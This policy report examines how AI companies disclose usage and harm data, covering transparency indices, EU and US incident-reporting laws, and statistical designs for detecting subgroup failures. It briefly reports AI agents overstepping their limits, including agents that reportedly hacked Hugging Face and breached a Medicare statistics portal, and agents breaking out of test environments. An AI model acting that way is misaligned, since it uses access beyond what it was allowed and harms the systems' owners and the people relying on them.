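*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their main model. The average total was about 41 out of 100. Scores were lower for usage data, such as how much people use a model and where, and for impact, which covers who uses it and in which products.

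| Share of points | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

These averages are also pooled figures. Without IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, the average falls to 13% for usage data and 18% for impact. Six of the 13 companies scored zero on usage data.

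The average total had been 58 in 2024, but the index changed a great deal between the two editions. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. They also assessed a different set of companies. Part of the fall therefore reflects a harder test, but the researchers also found real losses, including information that AI21 Labs had disclosed in 2024 and no longer did.

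A high score on the index is not evidence that a system works well for everyone. Companies earn credit for publishing statistics on where people use a model, but none of the indicators covers failure rates by country, language or group of users.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. It found that the public has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies that host their own models already have much of the data needed to estimate these rates.

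### What Partnership on AI recommends

Partnership on AI published its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* in July 2026 for companies to test. The draft recommends that companies disclose material information, meaning information whose omission could reasonably influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Its suggested measures include system performance, incident reports, audit results and effects on human rights. It also recommends that companies pay special attention to groups at risk of becoming marginalised and explain numbers in context.

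The standard does not require figures by country, language or any other fixed unit. It argues that AI metrics are at an early stage, that many effects are hard to quantify, and that unnecessary detail can bury what matters. This flexibility suits a standard meant for both hospitals and banks, but it lets each company choose the unit.

Whether a failure is material also depends on the reader. The 400 failures among Spanish speakers at hospital C would matter little to an investor in a large software company, but they could determine whether the hospital keeps the tool. The draft separates effects on a company's finances from effects on people. For effects on people, it suggests weighing how many are affected, how badly, and whether the harm can be put right. A company would have a strong reason to report the 20% failure rate if it applied those tests to each group separately, but might not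 if it applied them to the pooled rate of 2.36%.

Partnership on AI's earlier *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* was more specific, listing geography, sector and use case as useful breakdowns of usage. Breaking incidents down the same way would be even more informative.

### Why companies publish less

Privacy is a good reason to withhold data on small groups and individual conversations, but a weaker reason to withhold every breakdown from a service with 800 million users. A language spoken by 0.1% of them would have 800,000 users, and at the average rate about 1,200 of those would show signs of suicidal planning in a week. That is enough people to publish a rate without identifying anyone.

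OpenAI says its definitions and tools will keep changing, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A company can publish a range to show the uncertainty in its figures. It can also measure one period with both the old and the new method, so readers can see how much of a change came from the method.

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it thought the effects would be subtle. Anthropic said in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, but had done so because of the scale and complexity of the faults. If companies publish detailed accounts only after widespread complaints, failures that affect few people, or people who rarely complain, are the least likely to be described in detail.

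Some developers also have less to report. A company that lets people download a model cannot see how they use it on their own computers, though it can still report on any service it runs itself.

Wan and colleagues conclude that companies face little pressure to disclose more than basic information about how people use their models, and that most of the variation in disclosure is due to companies' choices. IBM's and Writer's scores support this, although a company with relatively few business customers may find it easier to describe its users than one with hundreds of millions of consumers.

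## Deciding how much detail oversight needs

Regulators and customers who want more detail than companies volunteer have to decide what to ask for. A good way to start is with the decision that the figures will inform. Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that investors, governments and civil society groups use company reports for different decisions, and that a single report may not satisfy them all. Regulators also make several kinds of decision, and each needs different figures:

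| Decision | Unit | Period | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a product or update | Each model version | Days or weeks since release | Uses |
| Inspect a site | Each hospital or employer, for similar cases | Long enough to rule out chance | Uses at that site |
| Warn a group of people | The group, in each place where the fault occurs | Since the fault began | People exposed |
| Change a rule | Each type of system, in the same categories every year | Several years | All uses in the sector |

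Suppose an update raises a tool's failure rate from 2% to 10% in the last week of a quarter. The quarterly rate would be only 2.6%, so a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the update needs a separate figure for each version. If one death has a clear cause, the regulator may not need a rate at all.

An inspection can start from coarser figures, because inspectors can find the rest on site. In the three-hospital example, inspectors with a report broken down by hospital would know to visit C, where they could read the failed answers and notice that most were in Spanish. A warning needs figures broken down by both hospital and language, so that it reaches only the patients affected. At five uses per patient, the affected group is 400 Spanish-speaking patients at C. A warning to all 2,000 Spanish speakers would alarm 1,600 people for whom the tool works normally.

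### What the laws require in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring subgroup results. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must tell organisations that deploy it how well it performs for the specific groups it is meant to be used on, but only "when appropriate". The provider can use its own test results and does not have to make them public.

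Article 13 does not apply yet because a regulation of July 8, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. In the first group, systems already on the market by the deadline are exempt unless they change substantially, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The first came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

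The amendment also lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when doing so is strictly necessary to detect bias. This should help teams whose privacy rules kept them from testing for unfairness, but it doesn't require anyone to test.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This duty has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the amended timetable does not postpone it (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). But the timetable does postpone most of the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those rules start to apply. For medical devices, paragraph 10 limits the duty to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries.

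The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation offered draft guidance, but Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the draft focuses on single failures and misses harm that accumulates. The 400 failures at hospital C could therefore go unreported, since each might be too minor to report on its own.

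Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty is already in force, as act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes an early test, in which OpenAI reported that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack at all. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

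California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the law's text, available from Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the number of people affected, or their language or location. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where members of the public can also file reports confidentially, but the state is required to review only those from developers.

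These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Instead, the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting on January 1, 2027, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. With few developers and incidents, the state may be able to publish little without identifying a company. Fischer and Presta say that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the law's narrow definition.

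New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Both take effect at the start of 2027. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and companies can be slow to report them voluntarily. For example, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal.

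In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance recommending that makers of AI medical devices test them on data from several sites and report performance for relevant subgroups of patients. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries, but those reports don't show how often the devices were used, so they can't give a rate of harm. A 2024 federal rule required vendors of certified health-record software to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply, including any outside test results and fairness measures. The health department proposed dropping that requirement in December 2025, so a hospital should check whether it still applies before relying on it.

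None of these rules would reliably expose the fault at hospital C. The incident laws cover severe single events, and a subgroup figure for Spanish speakers across all three hospitals would be 5.6%, not 20%.

### The case for coarse reports

Detailed reporting is expensive, especially for small organisations. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that the Act will cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Measuring failure rates at each site would add to that. The precision of a failure rate depends mainly on how many answers reviewers grade, so a clinic with 2,000 uses needs nearly as many graded answers as a hospital with 50,000. If each grades 300 answers at three minutes per answer, each spends 15 hours, but the clinic spends 25 times as much time per use.

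Detail can also cause harm. Readers can identify patients when a table divides them into very small groups. If a report shows that a chatbot's safety filter catches 95% of dangerous requests in English but only 40% in another language, attackers learn which language to use.

Detailed figures may also be easier to manipulate than one overall figure, because they leave more boundaries to adjust. A hospital that faces inspection when any group's failure rate exceeds 5% could grade borderline failures as successes, redraw the groups, or avoid measuring a group at all.

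Even honestly reported detail is of little use if nobody reads it. A regulator that tested 2,000 cells at the 5% significance level would get about 100 false alarms, and might not have the staff to investigate them. New York City's enforcement agency missed most of the potential problems in only 32 hiring audits. When EU lawmakers gave the AI Office more powers in July 2026, they stated in a recital that the Commission should give it enough skilled permanent staff (EUR-Lex). Orr (2026) warns in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detailed disclosure of training data may still not bring accountability if companies don't explain their choices.

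### The case for fine reports

An overseer can pool detailed records later but can't recover the detail from a pooled figure, so one who collects only totals has to know in advance which failures will matter. The people affected often can't supply the missing detail. For example, a Spanish speaker who gets a bad answer at hospital C has no way of knowing that one in five answers fails.

Breakdowns have mattered in real cases. In 2021 doctors noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in people vaccinated against COVID-19. According to Dai and colleagues, it became clear that the risk was concentrated in younger men only after researchers analysed reports to the US government's vaccine database. In another case, Mozilla collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching and found that people who did not speak English were worst affected.

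Dai and colleagues also give a counterexample, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's detailed public database of complaints about banks and lenders. The bureau concentrates on getting each complaint answered. Academics have found troubling patterns in the data, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that came from such patterns. The vaccine database was more useful because officials continually check it for unusual patterns.

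This evidence consists of individual cases, and people tend to remember the successes, but it suggests that records need to be detailed and that somebody has to be responsible for analysing them. Most objections to detail concern who sees it and who has to read it, and they are weaker as objections to recording it. The objection about cost still holds, although a vendor can often grade a sample from all its customers more cheaply than each clinic can grade its own.

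### Designs between the two

Tiered access gives the public a summary, the regulator more detail, and vetted researchers the underlying records. This addresses most of the privacy and security objections. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers this kind of access. California has only the first two tiers, a public summary and a confidential filing, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the state overlooked something. Tiered access also fails if the confidential filing is too coarse.

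A reporting trigger reduces how much an overseer has to read. The company normally reports pooled figures, but it must report a unit separately if that unit's failures pass a set limit. This requires the company to measure every unit, so an overseer should be able to audit the units that stayed below the limit.

Item-level records keep a row for each graded use, with its date and time, site, language, model version and result. If someone later suspects that the tool fails at night, they can regroup the rows by hour. But the more details each row contains, the easier it is to identify a patient.

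### Reports from the people affected

Aggregated individual reporting starts from people's complaints instead of a company's measurements. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test to find groups that a system harms disproportionately. It works in five steps:

1. An administrator decides which system to cover and who may report. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.
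2. Before any reports arrive, the administrator lists the groups to test and finds each group's share of all users. The administrator also chooses how far a group must be over-represented to matter, and an acceptable chance of a false alarm.
3. People report bad experiences, along with details that place them in groups.
4. After each report, the administrator updates a score for every group.
5. When a group's score passes a threshold, the administrator investigates.

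Let *μ* be a group's share of users and *β* the level of over-representation that matters. In one version of the test, each group's score starts at 1. A report from the group multiplies its score by 1 + *λ*(1 − *βμ*), and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − *λβμ*. The value of *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each report counts, and the researchers adjust it as reports arrive.

In the three-hospital example, Spanish speakers at C account for 2% of uses. If *β* is 2 and *λ* stays at 1, each report from them multiplies their score by 1.96, and every other report multiplies it by 0.96. If their true share of reports were 4%, double their share of uses, the score would not grow on average (0.04 × 1.96 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 1). It would then have at most a 1 in 120 chance of ever reaching the threshold of 120. Across all six cells, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, however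 often the administrator checks.

Spanish speakers at C account for 17% of the failures. If everyone reports failures at the same rate, the test would fire after roughly 60 reports. If one failure in 20 leads to a report, 60 reports would take about half a quarter to come in.

Unequal reporting is the test's main weakness. If Spanish speakers at C were half as likely to report a failure, perhaps because the form is in English, the test would need about 200 reports. If they were a quarter as likely, their score would tend to shrink, and the test would probably never trigger. Over-reporting raises a group's score instead. If a group has at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and it reports harm at most 1.25 times as readily as average, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

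Dai and colleagues tried three versions of the test on past reports of myocarditis, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. Each version flagged men aged 18 to 29 before any other group. With *β* at 2, the versions needed between 34 and 69 reports to do so, and reached that point between February 22 and March 28, 2021. With *β* at 3, they needed between 70 and 111. Correcting for the number of groups caused little extra delay. But the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis, and an administrator watching hundreds of possible side effects would need a stricter threshold. When two groups are equally over-represented, the test tends to find the larger one first.

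A developer that runs its own reporting system knows when it changed the AI and can fix faults, but it can also ignore or hide the results. An outside administrator can apply legal or public pressure but may run out of money. People can also flood a reporting system with false complaints, so reports are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for measuring a failure rate.

### Who chooses the unit

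A company could truthfully describe the same 2,360 failures in any of these ways:

| Grouping | Possible headline |
|---|---|
| None | The tool fails in 2.36% of uses |
| By hospital | No hospital has a failure rate above 4% |
| By language | No language has a failure rate above 6% |
| By hospital and language | One group has a failure rate of 20% |

A company that picks the grouping after seeing the results will be tempted to leave out the last line. To avoid this, it should file a reporting plan before collecting the data. The plan should set out the units, the period, the definition of a failure, the minimum counts and any trigger. The company should also explain its choices, as Orr argues about training data.

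No single party is well placed to choose every reporting unit. A vendor knows its model versions, a hospital knows its patients, and the people affected may know of failures that neither has noticed. Only a regulator can make different companies use the same categories. A rule could therefore name a few core units, as the Digital Services Act does with languages and New York City's Local Law 144 does with sex and race. It could then require each organisation to consult its users and add local units.

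Fixed units can miss new kinds of failure. The plan should therefore allow analysts to explore other groupings, as long as they label the results as exploratory and confirm them on new data.

### A schedule for the three hospitals

Suppose the 100,000 uses in the three-hospital example take place over three months, and the hospitals can grade 300 answers a month. The table compares four ways to divide those answers. In each case, an alarm goes off when any sample reaches the stated number of failures. The expected false alarms assume a true failure rate of 2% everywhere.

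| Monthly sample | Alarm at | False alarms per year | Chance of detecting C's fault in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from all uses | 12 failures | 0.23 | 5% |
| 100 from each hospital | 7 failures | 0.15 | 9% |
| 150 from each language | 8 failures | 0.27 | 61% |
| 50 from each cell | 5 failures | 0.23 | 98% |

Sampling by cell almost always exposes the 20% failure rate within a month, with the same amount of grading and about the same number of false alarms as a single random sample. Detecting the rise in the pooled rate from 2% to 2.36% would take about 12,500 graded answers. Each sample should include no more than one answer per patient.

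The cell alarm is less useful for other faults, so the hospitals should add two more alarms. If the failure rate doubled to 4% everywhere, the cell alarm would have only a 26% chance of going off each month, while an alarm set at 12 failures across all 300 answers would have a 54% chance. If a single cell had a 6% failure rate, the cell alarm would take nearly six months on average to go off. An alarm set at eight failures in that cell's 150 answers per quarter would have a 68% chance of going off each quarter. With all three alarms, the hospitals would expect at most about three false alarms every four years.

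When a cell triggers an alarm, reviewers should check it again before anyone contacts the regulator. They would grade another 200 answers from the cell and confirm the problem if at least nine failed. A cell with a normal 2% failure rate would have a 2% chance of failing this check, while one with a 20% rate would almost certainly fail it. If the second check takes two weeks, the regulator would hear about C's fault around six weeks after it began. By then, about 185 of the quarter's 400 failures would have happened. Any failure that seriously harms a patient should therefore go to the regulator at once, regardless of the failure rates.

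| Recipient | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the hospital | The failed answers themselves | As soon as reviewers find them |
| Regulator | Graded answers and failures in each cell, with model versions | Quarterly, and within days of a confirmed alarm |
| Vetted researchers | A row for each graded answer, without its text | On request |
| Public | The pooled rate, each cell's rate with its interval, and all confirmed alarms | Quarterly |

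The public report for the first quarter would probably show about 30 failures in 150 graded answers for Spanish speakers at C, with an interval from 14% to 27%. A normal cell with three failures would have an interval from 0.7% to 5.7%.

The schedule works only if the units and the normal failure rate stay fixed. If C divided its Spanish speakers among three wards and split the 50 graded answers among them, the chance of an alarm in the first month would fall from 98% to about 56%. If the normal failure rate were 3% rather than the assumed 2%, the cell alarm alone would go off falsely about 1.2 times a year. A vendor might then ask for a higher limit, which the regulator should grant only if the past data support it.

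With 200 hospitals and ten languages, there would be 2,000 cells and about 77 false cell alarms a year. Raising the alarm threshold from five failures to six would cut that to about 11, while the chance of catching a 20% failure rate in the first month would fall only from 98% to 95%. The grading workload would be a bigger obstacle, because 50 answers per cell would mean 100,000 answers a month. Checking each cell once a quarter would reduce the monthly work by two-thirds, but a serious fault could then go unnoticed for up to three months.
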